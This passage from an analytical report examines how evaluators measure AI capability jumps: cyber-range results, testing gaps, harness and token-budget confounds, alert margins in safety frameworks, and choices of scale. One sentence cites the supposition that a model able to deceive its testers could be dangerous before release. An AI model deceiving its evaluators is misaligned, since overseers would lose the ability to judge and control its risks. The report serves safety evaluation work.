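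Noise is an even less likely explanation when the gain recurs in independent tests. If two models were equally good, the older one could easily score zero out of ten on a single test while the newer one scored at least three. With three successes between them, the chance that all three came from the newer model is about 10.5%. The chance of that happening in all of three independent tests is about 0.1%.

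Mythos Preview also outperformed Opus 4.6 outside the Institute's tests. XBOW, a security company, had a team of ten experts test it independently. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview reduced the number of missed vulnerabilities by 42% compared with Opus 4.6, and by 55% when it had access to source code. Chance in the Institute's ten runs can't explain XBOW's result, but finding vulnerabilities is only part of taking over a network, so the result doesn't confirm the size of the gain on The Last Ones.

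Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on 291 cyber tasks. It found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This is independent evidence of rapid growth before Mythos Preview, but it can't show whether Mythos Preview departed from the trend.

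Agreement between suites rules out errors that are independent in each suite, but the suites can still share a limitation. The AI Security Institute's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks both support a large improvement, but both have too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview well, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

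## Long gaps between tested models, and conditions that change with them

A score can also jump just because evaluators waited a long time between tests. How many tiers models climb between two tests depends on how fast ability grows, how much time passes and how far apart the tiers are.

### Growth rate, waiting time and spacing

If ability grows at a constant rate, then

tiers crossed ≈ growth rate × time between tests ÷ distance between tiers

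If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks, then the horizons of two models released 9.4 months apart differ by two doublings, or a factor of four. On a ladder whose tiers contain tasks that take a skilled person 15, 30 and 60 minutes, each tier is one doubling above the last, so the models are two tiers apart.

The table shows the pass rates if each doubling of task length lowers the logit of success by 1.

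| Months since first test | 50% time horizon | 15-minute tier | 30-minute tier | 60-minute tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 4.7 | 30 minutes | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 9.4 | 60 minutes | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The first and last rows alone show all three tiers rising by about 40 points at once, but the middle row shows that the pace never changed.

When the interval between models isn't a whole number of tier steps, the number of tiers crossed depends partly on where the older model started. In seven months, the horizon doubles about one and a half times. If the older model was just short of a tier, its successor crosses two tiers, but if it had just passed a tier, its successor crosses only one. The same gain can therefore look like a jump after one release and ordinary progress after the next.

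The estimated rate also matters, though not much in this case. The Institute found that leaving out any single model gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts the gain over 9.4 months at 1.9 to 2.3 tier steps. Its earlier estimate of 8 months would have predicted only 1.2 steps, so anyone still using it would have been surprised by the second tier.

A long gap is a poor explanation for the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Only about two months separated the release of Opus 4.6 from the Institute's first results for Mythos Preview. At the 4.7-month pace, the formula gives horizon growth of about a third in that time, which is less than half a tier step on this ladder. The true interval may be longer than these dates suggest, since developers can finish a model well before anyone outside tests it.

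Evaluators can shorten the gaps by testing models from several developers. If three equally advanced developers each release a model every nine months, evenly staggered, a new model appears every three months and the best score rises by about 0.6 of a tier step each time. If evaluators compare each model only with its own predecessor, the gap is nine months again.

### A second checkpoint of Mythos Preview

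Testing between releases can reveal gains in capability. After its first report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a later checkpoint of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

If the Institute had tested only the newer checkpoint, completions of The Last Ones would have jumped from zero with Opus 4.6 to six in ten, and the first completions of Cooling Tower would have appeared at the same time. Because the Institute also tested the earlier checkpoint, the results show two smaller steps. Models first completed The Last Ones, the easier range, occasionally, then completed it more often and began to complete Cooling Tower.

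The difference between three successes and six could easily be chance, but the gain on Cooling Tower makes that less likely. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower and the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would show a combined gain this large only about 3% of the time. The newer checkpoint was probably better, but there were too few runs to estimate precisely how much better.

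The result also means that a large gain can occur within one named model, and the Institute concluded that jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". A chart with one point per model name hides this, because each point shows only the score of the version the evaluators received. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to expect more such changes. It says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

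A jump can remain even when models are tested more often. In the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, a skill appeared between one saved checkpoint and the next. In a case like that, extra tests would date the change more precisely without making it look gradual. If a tier's pass rate went from 5% to 80% between two checkpoints a week apart, that would rule out the long-gap explanation. Developers can run this check during training, but outside evaluators usually can't, because they see only the versions that developers give them.

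### Larger budgets for better models

Testing more often doesn't help if the test conditions change too. New models are often tested with a new harness, a larger token budget or more attempts per task, so the difference between two scores reflects both the model and the conditions. To separate the two effects, evaluators need to run the older model under the new conditions, the newer model under the old ones, or preferably both.

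Suppose two models would get the following pass rates on one tier.

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 27% | 38% |
| Newer model | 50% | 88% |

If evaluators tested the older model with the small budget and the newer one with the large budget, they would report a rise of 61 points. With equal budgets, the newer model is better by 23 points at the small budget and by 50 at the large one. Holding the budget fixed removes the confound, but the size of the gain still depends on the budget chosen, because the newer model makes better use of the extra tokens.

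The AI Security Institute measures cyber time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. This keeps the results comparable over time, but the institute acknowledges that both conditions understate what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that performance would improve further with more. It also reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. The gap between an old model and a new one would therefore tend to be wider at 100 million tokens than at 2.5 million, provided that neither score is close to the floor or ceiling.

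The small budget is better for judging whether a trend continues, and the large one is better for judging what an attacker could do. But it is a mistake to change the budget between one model and the next and then read the two scores as a trend. The Forum advises developers to prompt the models they compare in the same way and to test them at comparable stages of development. An unfinished checkpoint may do worse than a finished predecessor even if the completed model turns out to be no weaker.

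### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The best-known jump with changed conditions came in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Most people find the puzzles easy. Language models had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called this a "step-function increase."

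The two o3 scores come from the same 100 puzzles, with 6 samples per puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other. The extra samples raised o3's score by about 0.8 on the logit scale, whereas the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% was about 4.1. More samples are therefore unlikely to explain most of the jump. This evidence is indirect because it shows how more samples affected o3, not how they would have affected GPT-4o.

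For o3, the budget is also hard to separate from the ability. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning before it answers, and he argued that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these scores. If he is right, the ability to turn computation into correct answers was the new development, and an evaluator who held o3 to an older model's budget would have missed part of that ability.

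Two other facts give better reasons to doubt the size of the jump. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training contributed. The comparison with GPT-4o also leaves out o1, which had already scored far higher than GPT-4o, so the gain came in two large steps rather than one enormous one.

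The four slow years are also partly a floor effect. The jump was specific to language models. Chollet notes that basic brute-force search could reach up to 50% years before the jump, and that by the time it happened, a large ensemble of low-cost competition entries could score 81% on another private set of puzzles.

Even so, a rise of 4.1 logits within a year, after four years near the floor, fits Chollet's view that a new method had broken the trend better than it fits the view that only the budget changed. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so the puzzle scores and the later results under the same name come from different models.

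### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC Prize separated the effect of the harness much more clearly when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from the same organization, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

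ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores for four of the six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
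|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. When Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter. One plausible explanation is that Astra spent much of its effort in the Standard harness reconstructing what it had already worked out.

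News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested in the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Of the 92 points between the two scores, 55 remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter. Testing Sol in the Provider Adapter would show whether the difference between the models is larger or smaller there.

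The 55-point gain is large and was measured under fixed conditions, so the harness doesn't explain it. ARC Prize calls it "a noticeable step-function change", and its Greg Kamradt uses similar words on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*. But two models from one developer can't establish a step change, because a steep but continuous rise between them would have produced the same two scores.

ARC Prize also reports a nearly binary pattern in the best models that could make scores on this benchmark rise steeply. Once one of these models has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. Because of this pattern, a score designed to measure degrees of efficiency can behave much like an all-or-nothing score, with most of the change coming when a model understands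 the rules.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them separately. It regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between developers, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own features. Capability ladders would benefit from the same practice. A fixed harness would show the trend, and the best available harness would give a more realistic estimate of the danger, since attackers can use whatever works.

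### How much warning a steady trend leaves

Even if a multi-tier jump is entirely due to a long gap between tested models, the people who build safeguards still face several new tiers at once. To avoid this, evaluators can set an alert level below the dangerous one. How far below depends on how long it takes to test models and build safeguards.

Suppose evaluators test every T months, need A months to analyze a worrying result, and the developer then needs R months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, the best model is just under the alert level at one test. Ability then grows for T months before the next test and for another A + R months before the safeguards are ready. If horizons double every D months, the alert level has to be at least

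(T + A + R) / D

doublings below the dangerous level.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, detailed assessments of models near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks, so half a month is a reasonable value for A. Suppose R is three months, D is 4.7 months, and danger begins with tasks that take a person 60 minutes.

| Time between tests | Margin needed | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 doublings | 15 minutes |
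| 3 months | 1.4 doublings | 23 minutes |
| Continuous | 0.7 doublings | 36 minutes |

With tests every six months, the alert has to be two tiers below the dangerous level on the ladder of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. More frequent testing allows a smaller margin, but even continuous testing requires some, because safeguards take time to build.

Relying on an outdated growth rate is especially risky. Evaluators who tested every six months and assumed an 8-month doubling time would set the alert at about 26 minutes. At the faster pace, models would get from there to 60 minutes in about five and a half months, possibly before the next test. The alert could therefore fail even if the trend were steady throughout.

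How early a warning must come also depends on the threat. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access to a model, so testing before release may be early enough. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model able to act autonomously, or to deceive the people testing it, could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Some abilities would also matter early because a well-equipped adversary might steal the model during training.

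The calculation assumes steady growth. If ability can jump within a single training run, no margin based on the past trend is reliably wide enough, and frequent checks during training matter more than the size of the margin.

### Testing intervals and margins in safety frameworks

Developers' published frameworks generally require tests before major releases, but they now describe the necessary margin in words rather than numbers.

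Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific. It called for evaluations every three months and a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of evaluations in the first year finished three days late, and that the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, this change raises growth between evaluations from a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. The tests in one domain had also not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

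Under a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a report on the overall risk from the company's models every three to six months. Between these reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. That is only about a fifth of the 4.7-month doubling time, but the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model poses these risks, so any delay in the testing behind that determination also delays the analysis.

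Under one of its thresholds, Anthropic would treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it saw or expected progress at twice the earlier rate and automation was a plausible cause. The comparison includes the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, which reduces the influence of any single long or short gap between releases.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the reasoning behind the margin formula. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it compares checkpoints at the end of post-training with the last version it assessed, and repeats the full assessment if the gain is large enough to undermine its earlier safety case. This check could catch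 a change like the one between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints.

Google may also test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. It doesn't say how large the buffer should be or how fast progress must be to trigger a change, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is adequate.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this uncertainty partly by calling for "appropriate safety margins". For example, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The framework also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better harnesses may later elicit more capability from the same model. This is sensible given results like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, where a different harness added 37 points on the same day.

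Astra also shows how little time can pass between a warning and its confirmation. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did. A model at this level can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI requires safeguards for such models during development as well as at release, so a test shortly before release would come too late.

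The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies face fewer unexpected jumps when they raise capabilities in small, planned steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and that it has paused training or held back models when it needed more time. But if research continues while a model is held back, the next model to reach outside evaluators will include more months of progress, and their ladders will show a larger jump.

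## Choosing a continuous scale

Developers can't set a safety margin in doublings or months if their test only reports which tiers a model passed, so they need a continuous scale. Several are available, and each can show progress that tier thresholds hide. But the steepness of a curve depends on the scale, so no single scale is enough to establish whether the progress was abrupt.

### Success rates below the floor

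One continuous scale is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. Evaluators show the model a task followed by a reference solution and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each token of the solution. This measure can show improvement even in a model that fails every attempt.

But this probability can be far below the model's real chance of success. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that a task may have several valid solutions, and that different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. A model that gives each of a solution's 1,000 tokens a probability of 99% assigns only 0.004% to that solution, yet it might solve the task nearly every time in other ways. Among models that always succeed, differences on this measure may reflect style more than skill. The measure is also hard to apply to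 network attacks, where the right command depends on what earlier commands returned.

Hu and colleagues also object that a smooth substitute doesn't explain why the score people care about rises suddenly. Their alternative, PassUntil, keeps the pass-or-fail score and measures it more finely. The model attempts a task until it has succeeded r times, and if this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and allowed at most about 100,000 attempts.

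With this method, Hu and colleagues found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that would normally score zero. A rise from there to one in 1,000 is 4.6 logits, and a test with ten runs per task would almost certainly miss it. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's score on a set of programming tasks. The prediction was off by 0.05%.

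On some other tasks, success rates rose smoothly but faster than Hu and colleagues' scaling law predicts, which they call "accelerated emergence". They rule out one explanation based on multi-step reasoning and suggest that several circuits inside the model may be responsible. Finer measurement removed the apparent jump from zero, but it did not remove every departure from the expected curve.

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides small gains. Stopping at the first success also gives a very noisy estimate. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the first success will usually come between attempt 25 and attempt 3,700, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.03% and 4%. The average estimate would be almost seven times too high, because lucky early successes raise it so much. Waiting for a second success and using (r − 1)/(K − 1), where r is the number of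 successes and K is the number of attempts, removes this bias but not the noise.

Cost is the main obstacle to measuring low success rates on long attacks. If one run on a simulated network costs $400, then 100,000 runs cost $40 million. Google's limit of 200 attempts per challenge is more realistic but far too low to detect a success rate of one in 100,000.

### Cost per success

The same attempts also yield a measure in dollars or tokens:

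cost per success = average cost of an attempt ÷ success rate

For example, a model that succeeds 2% of the time at $4 per attempt costs $200 per success. If the next model succeeds half the time at $10 per attempt, the cost per success falls to $20. The success rate rises 25-fold, but the cost falls only tenfold for an attacker who can recognize a success and try again after a failure.

This measure can also separate models with perfect scores, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network.

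Cost per success has no finite estimate for a model that has never succeeded, so it reveals progress below a threshold only after the first success. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability, since a 90% price cut lowers it as much as a tenfold rise in the success rate. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. An average over many tasks can also mislead. If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average cost per success looks low, even though no amount of spending would get it to solve the other half.

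### Ability pooled across benchmarks

Success rates and costs describe performance on particular tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates a single latent ability from many benchmarks, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

The calculation starts with a table of about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most of the table is empty, because a typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, gives the equation that Epoch AI fits to the scores:

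score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a percentage. The slope α measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, and it treats each benchmark as a single task.

The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no useful test in common can still be compared through a third model that has informative scores on both of their tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model X scores 27% and model Y 88%, so Y is 3 units above X. Model Z scores 98% there, which is too close to the ceiling to be informative. On the harder benchmark, Z scores 50% and Y scores 12%, so Z is 2 units above Y and 5 above X.

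The zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI built a cyber version from about fifteen benchmarks. It entered each of the AI Security Institute's four tiers as a separate benchmark and scored the simulated networks by the average share of steps completed. It also had to adjust for tasks that nobody can solve. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 known vulnerabilities, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the required attack. Epoch AI therefore set a cap of 65% and counted that as a perfect score. A raw score of 60% would become 92%, moving it from 0.4 to 2.5 on the logit scale. Epoch AI found that its results were not sensitive to which cap it used, provided the cap was at least 50%, but the choice would matter more as scores approached the cap.

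Pooling partly solves the floor and ceiling problem, because an easier or harder benchmark can place a model that scores 0% or 100% on another. But it requires strong assumptions. On any one benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% must represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well. He expects a different curve to change the gaps between particular models more than the overall picture, but judging a multi-tier jump depends on the gap between two particular models.

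The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. The index began to rise faster in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests that part of this acceleration may be an artifact. Many benchmarks from that period test math, coding and reasoning, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The ratio rises to about two without regularization, a statistical adjustment that shrinks the estimated slopes. If the true ratio is two and the index uses 1.5, it would overstate gains on the newer benchmarks by a third relative to gains on the older ones.

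Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in time horizons and in a set of math benchmarks, though not in a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis replies that the time-horizon and math data also combine older tests with newer ones that distinguish more sharply between models. He concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive. Reasoning models may really have improved faster, and benchmark developers would have had good reason to test the skills that were improving.

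Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also doubts that distortions cancel out when many benchmarks are combined. Benchmarks resemble each other, so twenty that show the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

### Grading how models solve easy tasks

Pooling still needs some tasks that the best models fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the AI Security Institute and other groups, examines whether the way a model solves easy tasks can predict its performance on harder ones. The experiments used past models and covered science, math, coding and cybersecurity.

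The researchers selected up to eight models from each half-year. They counted a task as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. For each prediction, graders saw only transcripts of correct solutions to at most 100 saturated tasks and estimated a new model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks. The researchers then compared these estimates with the ability they had measured on the harder tasks using a latent-ability model.

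The best method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and predicts which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favors the first solution. Comparisons between older models of known ability show how to convert these choices into ability estimates for new models.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in science or math. In cybersecurity, hiding the models' tool use raised the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.79, so much of the useful information was in how the models used tools. Judging the models from one half-year cost $55 to $105.

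The baseline was easy to beat, however, because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would probably have done better. Pairwise judging's advantage also shrank when the researchers kept only tasks that every old and new model had solved, with its error rising from 19% to 49% of the baseline's.

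The method failed when reasoning models appeared, which is a more serious problem for detecting jumps. Judges based on models from late 2024 underestimated the math ability of five reasoning models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37.

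The relationship between a model's transcripts and its ability seems to have changed. The size of the improvement may not have caused the error, because in the main experiments the error did not grow as new models' lead over the best older model increased. Transcript grading could therefore miss a jump that comes from a new training method, so a low estimate for such a model is weak evidence that no jump occurred.

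### The scale determines the shape

The units of a continuous scale may not be equal in any useful sense, and Lewis and Vaintrob both argue that this undermines most claims about the size of jumps. An ordinary benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

Suppose every task on a test takes a person 30 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowers the logit of success by 1. Three successive models score 50%, 82% and 95%.

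| | Pass rate | Logit | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Second model | 82% | 1.5 | 86 minutes |
| Third model | 95% | 2.9 | 231 minutes |
| Gain from first to second | 32 points | 1.5 | 56 minutes |
| Gain from second to third | 13 points | 1.4 | 145 minutes |

Progress slows when measured in percentage points, stays almost constant in logits and speeds up in minutes. All three columns contain the same information, so more testing can't show which one gives the true shape of progress.

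The choice of scale also affects how early a model appears relative to the trend. Suppose the second model came out a year after the first, and the third six months after the second. Compared with a straight-line extension of the first year's progress, the third model is about one month late when progress is measured in percentage points, five months early in logits and 25 months early in minutes.

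Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores gives another continuous scale. For example, relabeling each score with the date when a model first reached it turns any continuously rising curve into a straight line.

Lewis compares METR's estimated 50% time horizons for Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). The increase of 426 minutes is larger than all progress from zero up to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings. He also finds that each doubling corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points on METR's tasks, so the exponential curve of time horizons and the fairly straight line of raw scores describe the same results.

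Logits are easier to defend as equal units than percentages, because in the Rasch model a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis accepts this but points out that the unit measures success at answering test questions, which need not be proportional to the ability people care about. The advantage disappears if tasks differ in slope. Without an assumption about the shape of the curve relating ability to success, the data determine only the order of the models.

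### Anchors outside the test

A scale has more meaning if something outside the test fixes its unit, as human time does for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this works only if human time predicts difficulty for AI, and that equal gains are comparable only if the relationship is the same along the whole scale. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, despite the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

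Even with human time as the anchor, progress can be measured in minutes or in doublings. Human times depend on who performs the task. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks from METR's codebase. If this factor were the same for every task, using the engineers' times instead of the testers' would divide every gain in minutes by ten but leave every gain in doublings unchanged. This is a good reason to measure progress in doublings. Minutes may still be better for estimating how much paid work a model could do.

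A scale could also be anchored to computation. For models trained in the same way, researchers can convert a score into the model size needed to reach it. In the earlier example of five-token answers, a rise from 1.8% to 37% corresponds to a hundredfold increase in parameters. Lewis sees scaling laws as one of the more promising starting points for a real unit of ability, but the conversion fails when developers change the training method or data, as they often do between the models on a capability ladder.

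Calendar time makes results easy to understand, and Epoch AI uses it to report how many months a model is ahead of trend. For a model behind the frontier, this measure doesn't depend on the scale. If a new model matches the best score from eight months ago, it is eight months behind whether scores are expressed in percentage points, logits or minutes. A model that sets a record has no earlier date to match, so its lead depends on how one extends the trend, and therefore on the scale.

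For some dangers, money is a more direct measure. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench has models attack smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) and measures the simulated dollars they steal. Epoch AI instead used the share of contracts exploited. The dollar total is closer to the harm an attacker could do, but it could jump because a model broke into one contract that held an unusually large sum. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option for AI as a whole, because people already care about their units.

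### Claims that survive a change of scale

Converting scores to a different scale doesn't change how the models rank if the scale preserves the order of the scores and the tasks stay the same, but using different tasks can reverse the ranking. Vaintrob gives the example of two Gemini 3 models on the math benchmark FrontierMath. One solved about 60% of the problems in the first three tiers and 5% of those in the top tier, while the other solved about 40% and 20%.

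Changing the scale also preserves intermediate results. If a checkpoint's true success rate lies between those of two released models, it lies between them on every such scale. Finding such checkpoints throughout the range between the two models would be good evidence that ability passed through the middle. A continuous change of scale can make a steep rise look gradual, but it can't fill the gap if ability really skipped the middle. However, a missing intermediate result is weak evidence of a gap unless evaluators tested checkpoints close together in training.

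Comparisons with past progress are still valid if the scale is stated. In the example with three models, the third gained almost as many logits in six months as the second had gained in twelve. This is better evidence of a trend break if evaluators chose the scale before seeing the result and earlier progress had been close to a straight line on it. The evidence is stronger still if the break also appears on other scales that have a reasonable justification.

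Claims that a jump was "steep", "twice as large" as another or "the largest yet" are justified only if they specify a unit and a reason for using it, and so are claims that progress was gradual. Neither a straight line in logits nor a steep curve in minutes shows whether ability rose at a constant rate or jumped.

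## Testing whether the hard tiers gained more than overall ability predicts

Evaluators can test whether the hard tiers improved more than results on the easier tiers would predict, even though no choice of scale can establish how fast ability rose.

### Level and shape

A model's pass rate forms a falling curve when plotted against task difficulty, and progress can change that curve in two ways. A shift in level raises the odds of success by the same factor at every difficulty, so the whole curve moves but keeps its shape. A change in shape raises the odds more at some difficulties than at others.

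Suppose a model solves 73% of easy tasks and 12% of hard ones. If its successor gains 1.5 logits on both tiers, it solves 92% and 38%. This equal gain is a pure shift in level. If the successor solves 92% and 60% instead, it has gained about 0.9 logits more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The Rasch model gives each AI model a single ability, so it allows only for shifts in level.

Results on the lower tiers roughly predict results on the top tier as long as only the level changes, but forecasts based on them will be too low if the shape changes in favor of hard tasks.

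*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for a change in shape by comparing models from before September 2024 with later ones. It treats OpenAI's release of o1-preview that month as the start of the era of reasoning models.

### Faster gains on longer tasks

They first used METR's results for about 33 models up to November 2025, from an older version of METR's task suite. They sorted the tasks into bands by how long a person needs to complete them and calculated how fast the pass rate rose in each band, in percentage points per year. The last column of the table gives the rates that a Rasch model implies for the later period.

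| Human time | Before September 2024 | After | After, according to the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

A single rising ability would produce much the same pattern as the first two columns of rates, which suggest that models had been improving mainly on tasks of a few minutes and then suddenly began to master long ones. When ability rises slightly, a task's pass rate p rises by about p(1 − p) times the gain in logits. That factor is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and only 0.02 at 2% or 98%. The band that improves fastest is therefore the one where models currently succeed about half the time, and this band moves up the difficulty scale as ability rises.

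For example, suppose ability rises by 1.5 logits a year, from 0 to 4.5, and three bands have difficulties of 0.75, 2.25 and 3.75. The pass rates would rise by the following percentage points:

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 36 | 23 | 7 |
| Medium tasks | 23 | 36 | 23 |
| Long tasks | 7 | 23 | 36 |

The fastest gains shift from short tasks to long ones even though the progress itself has not changed. On METR's data, the Rasch model correctly predicts that gains are fastest on tasks in the 15-to-60-minute band. Meng and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent shift toward harder tasks is an artifact, and they compare it to how the choice of metric can make an ability seem to emerge.

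But the Rasch model accounts for only about 13 of the 21 points gained per year on tasks over four hours, and it predicts nearly twice the actual gain on tasks of one to four minutes. Both errors would make sense if newer models had improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The exact bands deserve little weight, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. The top band also has little data, since the older suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

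METR's data can't show whether the models themselves caused the extra gain on the longest tasks, because newer models nearly always ran with newer harnesses. When Meng and colleagues limited the data to a harness that had run models from both periods, only one newer model remained in the top band, and it was not a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, had the same problem, and its extra gain on hard tasks was too small to distinguish from chance.

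### Separating the extra gain on hard problems

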